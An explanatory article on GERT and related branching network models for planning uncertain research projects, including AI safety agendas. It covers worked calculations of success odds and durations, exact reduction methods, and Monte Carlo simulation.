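# Branching Network Models for Research Projects with Uncertain Paths

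## From fixed milestone chains to networks that branch and loop

A branching network model is a diagram of a project whose steps may succeed, fail, need another try or give way to a different approach. The planner assigns each step a probability and a duration, and uses these to calculate how likely the project is to succeed and how long it will take. The best-known such model is the Graphical Evaluation and Review Technique, or GERT. Pritsker developed it as a consultant to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, under a contract with the space agency NASA, and presented it in *GERT* (Pritsker, 1966). Within three years, Pritsker and a co-author were applying it to research and development, which the planning charts of the time could not properly represent.

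Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same planning problem. An alignment agenda is a research programme that seeks a method for making AI systems act as intended. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* briefly summarizes the aims of dozens of them. Work on debate assumes that, in the limit, it is easier to argue convincingly for true claims than for false ones, and tries to use this to get trustworthy work from untrusted AI systems. Weak-to-strong generalization uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. The learning-theoretic agenda seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and AIs and defines what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. Aims like these can't be reduced to a checklist of tasks. The work may succeed, stall, or turn out to rest on a mistake, in which case the researchers may move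 to something else.

The length of a research agenda matters because it may have a deadline. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI systems to surpass humans at AI research in 2027, and gives a 35–65% chance that by the end of that year some AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli disagrees, partly because faster AI research need not speed up fields where data are slow to collect. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and concludes that strategies with a slow payoff are worth most in the later ones. An agenda that takes eight years from the end of 2026 would finish too late for the first date, just in time for the second and about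 a decade before the third. A funder choosing among agendas therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how long each will take.

Some researchers doubt that a long agenda loses its value when time is short, a view the post *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* takes in its title. In a comment on the post, Nikola Jurkovic describes the goal as working on long-term bets now so that AI agents can automate the work in a couple of years, and adds that the agents must then actually pursue that direction. Under this plan, someone still has to estimate how long it will be until AI agents can take over the work.

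Patel (2026), introducing the interview *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If he is right, a plan that names one approach and a completion date leaves out the possibility of failure, which is at least as likely as success.

### Charts in which every step happens

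The planning charts that GERT generalised date from the late 1950s. At the chemical company DuPont, an engineering control group began in late 1956 to ask whether computers could help it coordinate large projects. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, describe the result, the Critical Path Method or CPM. The planner draws each job as an arrow and joins the arrows in the order that the work demands: builders must put up the forms before they can pour the concrete. A job can begin only when all the jobs leading into its starting point are complete. If *t*ᵢ is the earliest time at which the project can reach point *i*, and *y*ᵢⱼ is the duration of the job from *i* to *j*, then

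*t*ⱼ = the largest value of (*t*ᵢ + *y*ᵢⱼ) over all jobs that lead into *j*, with *t*₀ = 0.

Suppose two jobs, of three and five weeks, must both end before a third job of two weeks can begin. The third job starts after week five and the project ends after week seven. The five-week job and the two-week job are critical, because any delay in either delays the whole project by the same amount. The three-week job can slip by up to two weeks without delaying the project.

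The US Navy developed the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT) at almost the same time. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) describes its use on the Polaris missile programme, which it treats as a network of events that must occur in a proper order. The responsible engineers estimate the time between one event and the next, and Malcolm and colleagues express these estimates as probabilities. Planners usually ask for an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic figure, and give the most likely one four times the weight of each of the others. For a step that might take two, four or twelve months, the expected duration is (2 + 4 × 4 + 12) / 6 = 5 months. Planners can thus use PERT to record uncertainty about how long a step will take, but not about whether it will work.

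In both methods the project carries out every job exactly once. Kelley and Walker number the points where arrows meet so that each arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. No sequence of arrows can then lead back to an earlier point, so no job can be repeated. The project also cannot skip a job, because an unfinished job holds up everything after it.

PERT and CPM require a project to take every path in its network. This does little harm for a building, because the builders know they will need the foundations and expect to lay them once. A research group may try something that fails, try it again in a different form, and then drop it for something else. Enlow and Pritsker (1969), in *Planning R&D Projects Using GERT*, say PERT and CPM do not suit research because they leave no room for an unused alternative or a second review of the same work. A planner using PERT would have to draw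 a separate network for each way the project might turn out, and if the researchers may retry a step any number of times, the number of networks is unlimited.

Wiest (1977), in *Project network models past, present, and future*, reports a more radical objection from a critic named Eyring, who argued that merely trying to list a project's necessary activities may reduce a research manager's flexibility. In Eyring's view, a skilful manager responds to new information by moving resources to more promising lines of work, even if this means scrapping the plan. A network with alternative paths only partly answers this objection, because the planner still has to list the alternatives beforehand.

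PERT's later history is consistent with the objection but does not prove it. According to Wiest, the word had almost disappeared from the vocabulary of the research and development community by the end of the 1960s, while a survey of large construction firms reported in 1974 found that more than 80% of the 235 that replied used critical path methods. But research contractors had other reasons to dislike PERT. The Department of Defense had forced it on them, the larger projects required three time estimates for each of tens of thousands of activities, and some companies produced PERT reports for the government while managing the work with their own systems.

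### Decision boxes, logical elements and a countdown

Attempts to make the charts more flexible began soon after PERT was introduced. Eisner (1962), in *A Generalized Network Approach to the Planning and Scheduling of a Research Project*, proposed a "decision box network", which generalises PERT by letting a research programme include alternative procedures for the same task. The planner estimates the probability of following each alternative and uses these estimates to rank the programme's possible outcomes by likelihood. Eisner also calculated the entropy of the process, a measure from information theory of how uncertain the outcome is. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of one bit, and this falls to about half a bit if one has a 90% chance. Eisner then added ordinary PERT time estimates to the network to get a schedule.

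*An Algebra for the Analysis of Generalized Activity Networks* (Elmaghraby, 1964) gives an algebra for networks in which some activities follow an event with certainty and others only with some probability. Events in these networks can also depend on one another in more complicated ways than in PERT. Elmaghraby suggested uses such as contract bidding and the flow of work through a shop. The algebra covers only activities whose duration is constant, as Pritsker points out, and this limit matters for research.

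Pritsker came to the subject through a RAND study of the terminal countdown of an Apollo space vehicle, which suggested that a countdown could be represented as a network. His memorandum sketches part of such a network, in which technicians must switch on the power, calibrate the stimuli and start the recorder before a test can begin. Depending on the test result, the countdown continues, or the technicians start a diagnosis or repeat the test. A PERT chart can show the preparations but not these alternatives. Pritsker wanted a method for networks in which activities might or might not happen and had random durations. The memorandum calls these stochastic networks, and GERT is the procedure for analysing them.

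### Branches and nodes

A GERT network consists of branches and nodes. A branch is a step between two nodes. It has a probability, *p*, that the project takes it once the project reaches the node where the branch begins, and a time, *t*, that the step requires if taken. The time may be a fixed number or a random variable. A node is a point where steps end and others begin. Its input rule determines when the project reaches it, and its output rule determines what happens next. Pritsker defines three input rules and two output rules. The research examples in the table illustrate how each might arise.

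| Rule | What it means | Research example |
|---|---|---|
| EXCLUSIVE-OR (input) | The project reaches the node when any incoming branch is complete. Only one of them can occur at a time. | Mathematicians settle a conjecture by a proof or by a counterexample. |
| INCLUSIVE-OR (input) | The project reaches the node when the earliest incoming branch is complete. Several may occur. | Two teams look for a working catalyst, and the project moves on as soon as either finds one. |
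| AND (input) | The project reaches the node only when all incoming branches are complete, at the time of the slowest. | An analysis can begin once the staff have both collected the data and calibrated the instrument. |
| Deterministic (output) | The project takes every outgoing branch. | After the approval of a trial, the staff recruit patients and order the drug at the same time. |
| Probabilistic (output) | The project takes exactly one outgoing branch. | A pilot experiment shows an effect, no effect or something ambiguous, and each result leads to different work. |

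Any input rule can go with either output rule, which makes six types of node. For example, the analysis in the third row would begin at an AND-probabilistic node if it could end in either a positive or a negative finding.

The choice of input rule changes the results considerably. For example, two branches might lead into the same node, one taking six months and the other ten, each with a 50% chance of occurring. Under EXCLUSIVE-OR, only one branch can occur, so the chances add up to one and the project always reaches the node, after eight months on average. If the branches are instead the work of two independent teams, then under INCLUSIVE-OR the project reaches the node in three cases out of four. It does so after an average of seven months and ten days, since the faster team sets the date whenever it succeeds. Under AND, both teams have to succeed, which happens in one case out of four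 and always takes ten months.

A loop is a branch, or a series of branches, that leads back to an earlier node. Pritsker shows that only a node with the EXCLUSIVE-OR rule can receive one. The project reaches a node with the AND rule only when every incoming branch is complete. A returning branch cannot start until the project has left that node, so the project would never reach it. At a node with the INCLUSIVE-OR rule, only the earliest arrival counts, so a returning branch would have no effect because it always arrives after the branch that first brought the project there.

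Enlow and Pritsker conclude that the possible PERT networks are a subset of the possible GERT networks. In a PERT network, every node has the AND input rule and the deterministic output rule. The deterministic rule gives each branch a probability of one, so the project takes all of them, and no loop is possible because an AND node cannot receive one. If branches *a* and *b* lead into a node from two earlier nodes, reached at times *T*₁ and *T*₂, the project reaches the new node at the larger of *T*₁ + *t*ₐ and *T*₂ + *t*_b. Kelley and Walker use the same rule for earliest times in CPM.

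A planner who switches to GERT can therefore keep a PERT-style chart for the parts of a project that have no alternative paths. Pritsker's launch network does this up to and including the terminal countdown, using AND nodes because every step must happen before lift-off. After that, the network branches. The vehicle can reach a successful orbit directly, if the boost phase works, or through a correction, if it first enters a wrong orbit. These two paths are mutually exclusive, and the node where they meet follows the EXCLUSIVE-OR rule. Several faults can lead to the node for an unsuccessful launch, which follows the INCLUSIVE-OR rule.

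### A research project in five milestones

Enlow and Pritsker applied the method to research in a study for NASA's Electronics Research Center. They assume a well-defined need and follow the project from there to a solution through five milestones. The researchers agree on a definition of the problem, complete the research and propose solutions, finish judging the proposals for cost and time, complete a prototype, and implement the solution. Four processes connect these milestones: creative thought, proposal evaluation, cost estimation and time estimation. Enlow and Pritsker represent creative thought only by its probability of success and its duration, without asking why one engineer consistently solves problems that another cannot.

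Their main example is a manufacturer of integrated circuits that needs extremely pure silicon crystals on which to deposit its microcircuits. The researchers break this need down into three objectives: find a substitute for silicon that is already pure enough, refine the crystals after growing them, or improve the growing process until the crystals need no refining. For the second objective they consider zone refining, which uses a change of phase, such as melting, to redistribute the impurities in a material. Manufacturers had already used it on germanium for transistors. The researchers finish defining the problem when they decide to investigate zone refining for changes from liquid to solid, solid to vapour and liquid to vapour.

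Three researchers then work independently on the change between solid and liquid. Each starts by reading the literature. After every source there is a large chance of consulting another, which the network shows as a loop, and a smaller chance of having learned enough to move on. The researcher next tries configurations of the refining apparatus, with a loop for each new trial, then looks for the best speed for moving the molten zones through the material.

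Longer loops run backwards across these stages. Tests may show that the container is contaminating the silicon, and the researcher then has to find a completely different configuration or even go back to the library. The researcher may also have to return from the apparatus to the literature for a more precise value of the distribution coefficient, the ratio of the impurity's concentration in the solid to that in the liquid.

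Proposal evaluation uses the other two input rules. Acceptance is an AND node because a proposal must meet the limits on both cost and time, and rejection is an INCLUSIVE-OR node because failing either limit is enough. Enlow and Pritsker then merge the two checks into a single activity, because a network with only EXCLUSIVE-OR inputs and probabilistic outputs is easier to analyse. After three rejections the researchers stop and re-examine the need. The network shows the three attempts one after another instead of as a loop, since Enlow and Pritsker accept a loop only where a new attempt starts from the same position as the last.

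From here the network becomes simpler. The researchers may build a physical model, work out a mathematical one, or do both. In the silicon example they study the size and shape of the molten zone mathematically while they experiment, so using only one kind of model gets a probability of zero. Implementation, a series of production runs, is a single branch.

The complete network has no node for failure. Enlow and Pritsker count a project as failed if the expected time to reach its last node is longer than management's limit. Taylor and Moore (1978), in *Project Management Using GERT Analysis*, draw a research project with five similar stages, but in their network an attempt to propose a solution can end in four ways. The researchers may redefine the problem because they got it wrong, go back to do more research, move on to a prototype of their proposal, or conclude that no solution exists,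 which ends the project at a node marked "washout". This seems better for research, because without such a node failure can appear only as delay, and more time doesn't make a refuted idea correct.

Enlow and Pritsker quote Raoul Freeman, who surveyed research on R&D management in 1965, as saying that network planning assumes someone can draw up an appropriate network for the project and make realistic estimates for its activities. GERT adds to both demands, since the planner must foresee the alternatives as well as the steps and assign a probability to each alternative. The silicon example may make this look easier than it is, because zone refining was already an established technique when Enlow and Pritsker wrote, and they knew which approach to draw in detail.

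### The example project

A much smaller network is enough to show how these models work. The example uses an invented project and made-up numbers. The project has two routes, A and B, which are approaches that could each reach its goal alone.

The researchers begin with route A, where each attempt takes one year. In 30% of cases the attempt succeeds and the project reaches its goal. In 40% it fails in a way that the researchers can fix, and they try route A again. In the remaining 30% they learn that route A cannot work, and they turn to route B. Route B consists of a single two-year attempt, which succeeds in 40% of cases. In the other 60%, the project ends without a result.

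| Branch | From | To | Probability | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A succeeds | Route A | Success | 0.3 | 1 year |
| Route A fails in a fixable way | Route A | Route A (loop) | 0.4 | 1 year |
| Route A proves unworkable | Route A | Route B | 0.3 | 1 year |
| Route B succeeds | Route B | Success | 0.4 | 2 years |
| Route B fails | Route B | End without success | 0.6 | 2 years |

The network has four nodes. The nodes for route A and route B have probabilistic outputs, because each attempt has exactly one outcome. The other two nodes end the project. All four have the EXCLUSIVE-OR input rule. For example, two branches lead to success, but no single run can take both, since the researchers start on route B only after they have given up route A. The network also makes a strong assumption about research, which is that the three probabilities stay the same each time through the loop,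 so an attempt that follows four fixable failures still has a 30% chance of success.

A PERT chart of the same project would have to either include route B or leave it out. The chart gives a duration of one year with route A alone and three years with A followed by B. In both cases, the project is certain to succeed. In the branching network, a run can end in success after one year or in failure after three. In about three runs out of a thousand, the researchers go round the loop five times and succeed with route A in the sixth year.

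## Calculating the odds and the duration exactly

The example project can succeed in its first year, its sixth or its sixtieth, so a planner can't find its odds by listing every possible run. Pritsker found a way to add up all the runs at once, provided every node in the network has the EXCLUSIVE-OR input rule, under which only one incoming branch can occur at a time. The planner replaces groups of branches with single equivalent branches until only one is left. That branch has the same probability and the same spread of times as the whole network.

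### Three reductions

Two branches are in series when the second begins where the first ends. The project must take both, so their probabilities multiply and their times add. A one-year step with a 50% chance, followed by a two-year step with an 80% chance, is equivalent to a three-year step with a 40% chance.

Two branches are in parallel when they join the same two nodes. The project takes one or the other, so their probabilities add. Their equivalent time is an average weighted by probability, (*p*ₐ*t*ₐ + *p*_b*t*_b) / (*p*ₐ + *p*_b). If one branch has a 20% chance and takes one year, and the other has a 60% chance and takes three, the project reaches the second node in 80% of cases, after an average of 2.5 years. Dividing by 0.8 restricts the average to those cases.

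The third case is a self-loop, a branch *b* that returns to the node it left, while branch *a* leads onward. The project may take *a* at once, with probability *p*ₐ, or after one turn of the loop, with probability *p*ₐ*p*_b, or after *n* turns, with probability *p*ₐ*p*_bⁿ. These terms add up to

*p*ₐ(1 + *p*_b + *p*_b² + …) = *p*ₐ / (1 − *p*_b).

On average the project goes around the loop *p*_b / (1 − *p*_b) times before leaving, so the mean time is *t*ₐ + *t*_b · *p*_b / (1 − *p*_b). In the example project, each attempt at route A succeeds with probability 0.3 and loops with probability 0.4. Route A therefore eventually succeeds with probability 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, after 1 + 0.4 / 0.6 = 1.67 years on average. Removing the loop also divides the probability of switching to route B by 0.6, which makes it 0.5.

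The planner cannot tell from a mean of 1.67 years how often route A will take four years. Because these averages only partly describe the time, Pritsker replaced them with a function from which the planner can recover the whole distribution.

### One function for probability and time

The moment generating function of an uncertain time *t* is the average of *e*ˢᵗ over all the values that *t* can take. Here *e* is the base of natural logarithms, and *s* is a dummy variable that stands for nothing in the project. If a step takes one year or three years with equal chances, then

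*M*(*s*) = 0.5*e*ˢ + 0.5*e*³ˢ.

At *s* = 0 this function equals one. Its slope there is the mean time, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 years. Its second derivative there is the mean of the squared time, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. Subtracting the square of the mean, 4, leaves a variance of 1, so the standard deviation is one year.

Because *e* raised to a sum is a product, adding two independent times multiplies their moment generating functions. Probabilities in series multiply too. Pritsker therefore gave each branch a single function,

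*w*(*s*) = *p* · *M*(*s*).

For two branches in series, the equivalent function is *w*ₐ*w*_b. For two in parallel, the project takes the first with probability *p*ₐ and the second with probability *p*_b, so the functions add to *w*ₐ + *w*_b. A self-loop is equivalent to infinitely many parallel branches, one for each number of turns, and its function is *w*ₐ / (1 − *w*_b). Setting *s* = 0 in any of these functions gives the probability of taking the equivalent branch, and dividing *w*(*s*) by *w*(0) gives the moment generating function of the time for runs that take it. For the self-loop with fixed times, this yields the mean found above and a variance of *p*_b*t*_b² / (1 − *p*_b)².

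A branch with a random duration needs no special treatment, because the planner uses that duration's moment generating function. Pritsker ran one network with a loop under several assumptions about the branch times, keeping each branch's mean the same. The mean total time was 9.33 in every case, but the variance rose from 4.4 with fixed times to 41.1 with exponential ones. With exponential times, the chance that an unfinished step ends in the next week does not depend on how long it has already run.

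The function can also include cost if the planner adds a second dummy variable. Pritsker applied this to a published example, a firm's research on a control for a high-temperature system. There is a 70% chance that electrical control is feasible. If it is, there is an 84% chance that at least one of two electrical designs proves suitable, and then a 70% chance that the unit costs less than the market price. Electrical control therefore leads to a marketed product in 41% of cases, after an average of 16 weeks of effort and about $76,600 in spending.

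### Several loops at once

Pritsker took an example with two loops from the statistician Parzen. The thief of Bagdad sits in a dungeon with three doors. One leads straight to freedom, and the other two lead into tunnels that return him to the dungeon after one and three time units. He learns nothing from a wrong choice, so the odds never change. The *w* values of two loops at the same node add, like those of parallel branches, which gives *w* = *w*_F / (1 − *w*_S − *w*_L), where F is the door to freedom, S the short tunnel and L the long one. If each door is equally likely, the thief escapes after four time units on average.

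When loops run through different nodes, the planner needs Mason's rule, which comes from the theory of signal flow graphs, diagrams that represent sets of linear equations. A path here is a way from start to finish that visits no node twice, and its function is the product of the functions of its branches. A loop's function is likewise the product around the loop. Then

*w* = [sum over paths of: path × (1 − *L*₁′ + *L*₂′ − …)] / (1 − *L*₁ + *L*₂ − …).

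*L*₁ is the sum of the values of all the loops, *L*₂ is the sum of the products of every two loops that share no node, and so on for sets of three or more. The primed sums leave out any loop that shares a node with the path. The formula includes products of pairs because separate loops act independently. For example, if a path passes through two nodes that each have a self-loop, reducing the two loops in series gives the denominator (1 − *w*₁)(1 − *w*₂) = 1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂ + *w*₁*w*₂.

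Pritsker demonstrated a computer program for the method on networks including one with three loops. From node 3, the project goes to node 5 (probability 0.6, two time units) or node 6 (0.4, four units). Node 5 leads to an end at node 7 (0.8, no time) or back to node 3 (0.2, seven units). Node 6 leads to a different end at node 8 (0.7, no time) or to node 4 (0.3, six units), and node 4 leads to node 5 (0.3, five units) or back to node 6 (0.7, two units). To find the chance of ending at node 7, the planner lists the paths and loops.

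| | Nodes | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First path | 3, 5, 7 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 2 |
| Second path | 3, 6, 4, 5, 7 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0288 | 15 |
| First loop | 3, 5, 3 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 9 |
| Second loop | 4, 6, 4 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 8 |
| Third loop | 3, 6, 4, 5, 3 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0072 | 22 |

The first two loops are the only pair that share no node, so the denominator at *s* = 0 is 1 − 0.12 − 0.21 − 0.0072 + 0.12 × 0.21 = 0.688. The first path touches every loop except the second, and the second path touches every loop, so the numerator is 0.48 × (1 − 0.21) + 0.0288 = 0.408. The project ends at node 7 with probability 0.408 / 0.688 = 0.593.

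To find the mean time, call the numerator *N* and the denominator *D*. Differentiating multiplies each term by its time, and the mean is *N*′/*N* − *D*′/*D* at *s* = 0, where the primes now stand for derivatives. This gives 0.384 / 0.408 + 2.49 / 0.688 = 4.56 time units, which matches Pritsker's output. Few runs take close to the mean time. About 81% of the runs that reach node 7 go straight there in two units, and the others average more than 15.

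### The example project solved

The example project has two paths to success and one loop. The first path is a success on route A, with the function 0.3*e*ˢ. The second is a failure on A followed by a success on B, with the function 0.3*e*ˢ × 0.4*e*²ˢ = 0.12*e*³ˢ. The loop is 0.4*e*ˢ and touches both paths, so Mason's rule gives

*w*(*s*) = (0.3*e*ˢ + 0.12*e*³ˢ) / (1 − 0.4*e*ˢ).

At *s* = 0, this is 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.70, the probability that the project succeeds. The reductions give the same result, since the project succeeds by route A in half of all runs and by route B in 40% of the other half.

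The numerator describes a successful run without its retries, which lasts one year with probability 0.30 / 0.42 and three years with probability 0.12 / 0.42. Its mean is 1.57 years and its variance is 0.82. The denominator adds the time spent on retries, which has a mean of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 years and a variance of 0.4 / 0.6² = 1.11. The mean time given success, the average over only the runs that succeed, is therefore 1.57 + 0.67 = 2.24 years, and the standard deviation is √(0.82 + 1.11) = 1.39 years.

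Since all the durations are fixed, the planner can also recover the entire distribution by writing the fraction as a series:

*w*(*s*) = 0.3*e*ˢ + 0.12*e*²ˢ + 0.168*e*³ˢ + 0.0672*e*⁴ˢ + 0.0269*e*⁵ˢ + …

Each coefficient is the chance of succeeding in that year. Adding them up gives a 42% chance of success within two years, 59% within three and 68% within five. Pritsker also mentions the shortcut of assuming that the time follows a normal distribution with the calculated mean and variance. This works badly here because a normal distribution with a mean of 2.24 years and a standard deviation of 1.39 years puts about 5% of successes before the project has begun.

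Only 30% of runs succeed within one year, the duration a planner would read off a PERT chart of route A alone. After two years, the project is still more likely than not to have no result. Adding a margin would not fix the one-year estimate, because 30% of runs never succeed.

Pritsker also proposed calculating how much the results change when one branch changes. If route B's chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the project's chance rises from 0.70 to 0.75. The effect of raising route A's chance of success by 0.1 depends on which other outcome becomes less likely, because the probabilities leaving a node must add up to one. If fixable failures become less likely, the project's chance rises to 0.74. If it becomes less likely that route A proves unworkable, the project's chance rises to 0.80.

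### Short averages and missed deadlines

The chance of success by a deadline is the chance of succeeding at all multiplied by the chance that a successful run finishes in time. For the example project at three years, this is 0.70 × 0.84 = 0.59. The time given success affects only the second number, so it can be short even for a project that rarely succeeds. A cut-back version of the example project shows how this happens.

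| Plan | Chance of success | Mean time given success | Success within three years | Success within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at route A, then stop | 0.30 | 1.00 year | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Route A with retries, no route B | 0.50 | 1.67 years | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Route A with retries, then route B | 0.70 | 2.24 years | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Retries and the second route raise the chance of success, but they also raise the average duration of successful runs, because the successes they add finish late. A funder who ranked the plans by average time given success would choose the one that stops after a single failure.

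Even when success is certain, a plan's mean duration doesn't show how likely it is to finish on time. Suppose one plan always takes four years, while another takes two or five years with equal odds. The second has the shorter mean, 3.5 years, but only a 50% chance of meeting a four-year deadline. Tao, Su and Javed (2022), in *Time-cost trade-off model in GERT-type network with characteristic function for project management*, prove that the plan with the shortest expected time need not have the best chance of finishing on time, contrary to what earlier work had assumed. They instead minimize the mean among plans whose chances of finishing on time and within budget stay above a required level.

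The spread of the step durations also matters. If every step of the example project had an exponentially distributed duration with the same mean as before, the chance of success would still be 0.70 and the mean time given success would still be 2.24 years. But the standard deviation would rise to 2.18 years, and the chance of success within three years would fall from 59% to 51%.

### Steps that wait for one another

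The method depends on adding times along a path and choosing between paths, so it doesn't apply to a node with the AND rule, which the project reaches only when the last of several branches finishes. Pritsker gives an example with two branches leading into such a node. One always takes eight time units. The other takes ten in 70% of cases and no time in the remaining 30%, so its mean is seven. The project reaches the node after ten units in 70% of cases and after eight in the rest, an average of 9.4. Taking the larger of the two branches' means would give an estimate of eight.

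PERT has the same flaw across a whole project, since it uses only the path with the longest mean duration and ignores the chance that another will take longer. Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, say that the resulting bias is always optimistic. They cite an analysis by MacCrimmon and Ryavec that found errors in the expected duration of up to 33% in extreme cases, and under 5% or 10% in realistic ones.

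To get the right answer, the planner needs the full distribution of each branch's finishing time. If *F*ₐ(*t*) is the chance that branch *a* has finished by time *t*, then the chance that two independent branches have both finished is *F*ₐ(*t*)*F*_b(*t*). At an INCLUSIVE-OR node, where the earliest arrival counts, the chance that neither has finished is (1 − *F*ₐ(*t*))(1 − *F*_b(*t*)). These formulas are simple, but they use distribution functions, while the *w*-function uses moment generating functions, and converting between the two takes a difficult integral at every such node.

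Exact calculation is harder when paths share a step, because their times are not independent. Pritsker gives the example of a PERT network with only four nodes and five activities, each with three possible durations. The formula has 729 terms because one activity has to appear twice, but only 243 of them correspond to combinations that can occur. Loops before an AND node make the number of possible durations infinite. In one network with two loops, the ten shortest durations account for only 76% of the probability.

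Pritsker found no general solution, and a later result suggests why. *Computing the Expected Execution Time of Probabilistic Workflow Nets* (2018) shows that finding the expected time of a related kind of network is #P-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the network's size. The proof starts from PERT networks in which each activity has two possible durations.

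Sullivan and Hayya describe two partial remedies. The planner can replace small pieces of the network that have a known solution with single activities, but one such algorithm took thirty seconds on a computer of the time to remove seven activities. Kleindorfer's 1971 method gives only upper and lower bounds on the distribution.

The algebra also fails when steps share staff, because every reduction assumes that a branch's time does not depend on what happens elsewhere. If two steps need the same engineer, one must wait, and its finishing time depends on when the other began. Pritsker met a related problem in a programme of three projects that all had to succeed. When one failed, the others continued in the model even though the programme could no longer succeed. He called this unrealistic and suggested some kind of switch that could halt a project in response to results from another.

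### Later exact methods

Some later work calculates more from Pritsker's networks. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Schedule risk analysis for new-product development*, use the characteristic function, which replaces the *s* in the moment generating function with an imaginary number. The characteristic function exists for every distribution, whereas some distributions that allow for very long delays have no moment generating function. A numerical inversion formula then gives the probability distribution of the completion time. They use this to calculate a measure of schedule risk that accounts for both the chance of missing a due date and the loss from missing it. The method adds nothing to the series above for the example project, whose durations are fixed, but it is more useful when the durations of the steps vary, as they do in most research.

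A second line of research handles steps that must wait for others to finish. It starts from a method that Kulkarni and Adlakha published in 1986 for PERT networks with exponential durations. The model's state records whether each activity is waiting, running or finished, and changes whenever an activity ends. The state can leave out how long an activity has been running, because under an exponential distribution this does not affect the time left. The model can handle AND nodes because the state includes which activities are unfinished.

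Few real tasks have exponential durations, so later models build each duration from a sequence of exponential phases, which gives it a phase-type distribution. Three equal phases, for example, give a standard deviation of 58% of the mean, compared with 100% for a single phase. *A Kronecker Algebra Formulation for Markov Activity Networks with Phase-Type Distributions* (2021) uses these phases to calculate the whole distribution of a project's duration. The phases make the number of states grow rapidly, so the method describes the system in a compact form without listing every state. The method assumes unlimited staff.

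Creemers, in *Minimizing the expected makespan of a project with stochastic activity durations*, adds limits on staff and other resources. In each state, an activity can start only if the ones before it are complete and the resources it needs are free. The calculation works backwards from the end of the project to find the best activity to start in every state. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing what to do next based on what has happened so far, because start dates can't be fixed before the durations of earlier activities are known. The approach works best for small and medium-sized projects whose durations vary a good deal, because nearly predictable activities need many phases.

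Like PERT, both phase-type models assume that every activity happens once, so they leave out retries and abandoned routes. Markov chains can represent these too. With exponential durations, the example project is a chain with four states: working on A, working on B, success and failure. But if several teams try different routes at once, retry them and share a laboratory, the chain soon has too many states to manage, and planners usually turn to simulation. Pritsker's *User Manual for GERT Simulation Program* describes one such program, which accepts all three input rules.

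## Simulating a network by Monte Carlo

When a planner can't calculate a network's results exactly, Monte Carlo simulation can estimate them. A computer simulates the project from start to end many times, using random numbers to decide what happens at each step, and counts the results. The method needs the same probabilities and durations as the exact solution, but it works with every kind of node.

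### The procedure

1. Set the clock to zero and begin at the first node.
2. At a node with a probabilistic output, draw a random number between 0 and 1 to choose one outgoing branch. At a node with a deterministic output, start all of them.
3. Draw a duration for each branch that starts, and add it to the time at which the branch began. This gives the branch's finishing time.
4. Find when the project reaches the next node. At an AND node this is the largest of the finishing times, and at an INCLUSIVE-OR node the smallest. At an EXCLUSIVE-OR node only one branch arrives, and its finishing time counts.
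5. If a branch leads back to an earlier node, return there with the clock still running and make fresh draws.
6. Stop when the project reaches an end node, and record the node and the time.
7. Repeat the whole procedure for the chosen number of runs.
8. Tabulate the results. The share of runs that stop at an end node estimates its probability, and the times of those runs estimate its distribution.

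In the example project the durations are fixed, so the computer draws random numbers only for the outcomes. At route A, a number below 0.3 means success, a number from 0.3 to 0.7 means a fixable failure, and a higher number means the route can't work. At route B, a number below 0.4 means success. Suppose the computer draws 0.52 and 0.18 in one run, and 0.91 and 0.64 in the next.

| Run | Attempt | Random number | Outcome | Clock afterwards |
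|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Route A | 0.52 | Fixable failure | 1 year |
| 1 | Route A | 0.18 | Success | 2 years |
| 2 | Route A | 0.91 | Route A proves unworkable | 1 year |
| 2 | Route B | 0.64 | End without success | 3 years |

From these two runs, the planner would estimate a 50% chance of success and an average duration of two years if the project succeeds. The exact values are 70% and 2.24 years, and the estimates approach them as the number of runs grows.

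Pritsker's simulation program carries out the fourth step by counting arrivals at each node. The user sets how many arrivals release a node, which is one for either OR rule and more than one for AND. The program handles the ends of project steps in order of time, so the first arrival at a node is the earliest and the last is the latest. For each end node, it prints the probability of reaching it and the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and histogram of the time.

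A simulation can also record other quantities that depend on the path, such as cost. Enlow and Pritsker show a small network in which two paths to success both take four time units, but one costs $120 and the other $60. They changed the program to add up the cost of each run, so that a manager could see what the project costs in the runs that succeed by a given date.

### Why exact calculation gives out

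*Computing the Expected Execution Time of Probabilistic Workflow Nets* shows that finding the expected time of a network with AND nodes is #P-hard. The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", contains problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check, such as counting the true/false assignments that make a logical formula true. A fast method for solving any #P-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem in #P. It would also prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is easy to solve, which few computer scientists believe.

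Suppose a project has 30 steps, each of which takes either no time or one month with equal odds, and the whole project also always takes either no time or one month. The steps have about 1.07 billion equally likely combinations of durations. The project's average duration in months is the number of combinations in which it takes a month, divided by the total number of combinations. Anyone who knew the exact average could therefore calculate how many combinations make the project take a month.

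The problem remains #P-hard even if the network has no loops, every step takes zero or one time unit, and every choice is between two equally likely options. Guaranteeing an approximation within any error the user chooses is equally hard. Monte Carlo simulation doesn't contradict this, because its estimates are only probably close, and each additional decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs.

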